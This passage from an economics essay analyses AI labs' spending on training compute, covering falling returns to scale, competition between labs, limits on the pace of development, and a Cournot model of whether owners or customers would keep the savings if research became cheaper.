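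**Falling returns to scale.** Amodei thinks each additional dollar spent on training eventually buys too little. In his example, a lab that puts 70% of a $100 billion compute budget into training instead of 50% spends another $20 billion but makes its training only 1.4 times as large. It might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers. Spending on compute also can't outgrow the economy forever. Amodei points out that labs' compute has been tripling each year, while he expects the world economy to grow by 10% to 20% a year even with advanced AI.

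Dwarkesh Patel replied that the extra compute is worth buying if a competitor is buying it. This is close to Sutton's argument. A small improvement may matter little to any one customer, but a lab will still pay heavily for it if the slightly better model wins most of the sales. Falling returns will therefore stop labs from raising their budgets only if customers stop caring about small differences in quality, or if nobody can afford the next increase.

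**Limits on the pace of development.** When Dylan Patel gave his interview, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and had paused training for two weeks, and he believed Anthropic was also withholding its best model. Such a delay doesn't necessarily save money, because the lab has already paid for a model it can't yet sell, while rivals catch up with the products it does sell. Anthropic's safety rules could also slow it down. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its definition of AI dramatically accelerating research progress, which would bring additional requirements.

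A legal limit on training that applied to every lab would let each one spend less on it without falling behind the others, which no lab can do alone. Owners would benefit less if the limit left out open-weight developers in other countries. Those developers could keep improving their models while the labs did not, and the labs would have to cut their prices.

### Who would keep the savings

The Cournot example suggests that owners would gain at first if research became cheaper, because the price depends on the cost of serving customers and the number of labs, not on what each lab spent on research. If three labs each cut research spending from 200 to 100, each lab's profit rises from 25 to 125 and customers pay the same price.

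But cheaper research also makes it easier for new labs to compete.

| Labs | Price | Gross profit each | Profit after research of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 225 | +125 |
| 4 | 52 | 144 | +44 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

A fourth lab can now make money, and a fifth can break even. Once both have entered, the owners make no profit and customers pay 50 instead of 55. The savings could disappear even sooner if the labs compete directly on price and customers can switch easily.

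Dylan Patel thinks customers receive most of the value that AI models create. He gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says earns far more from using Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns from selling to it.

The owners' share would depend on why spending had slowed. If returns to scale fell, rivals with smaller budgets could come close to matching the best models, and customers would probably get most of the savings. If chips or power were scarce, newcomers would struggle to enter, but suppliers could raise their prices. Owners would do best if the leading labs had secured cheap compute on long contracts and something other than the cost of research kept new rivals out, such as hard-to-copy expertise or a licence few companies could get. Amodei says this protection might fail if AI models learn to build other AI models. The skill of making them could then spread through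 the economy, and the labs might lose the advantage that lets them charge customers more than it costs to serve them.
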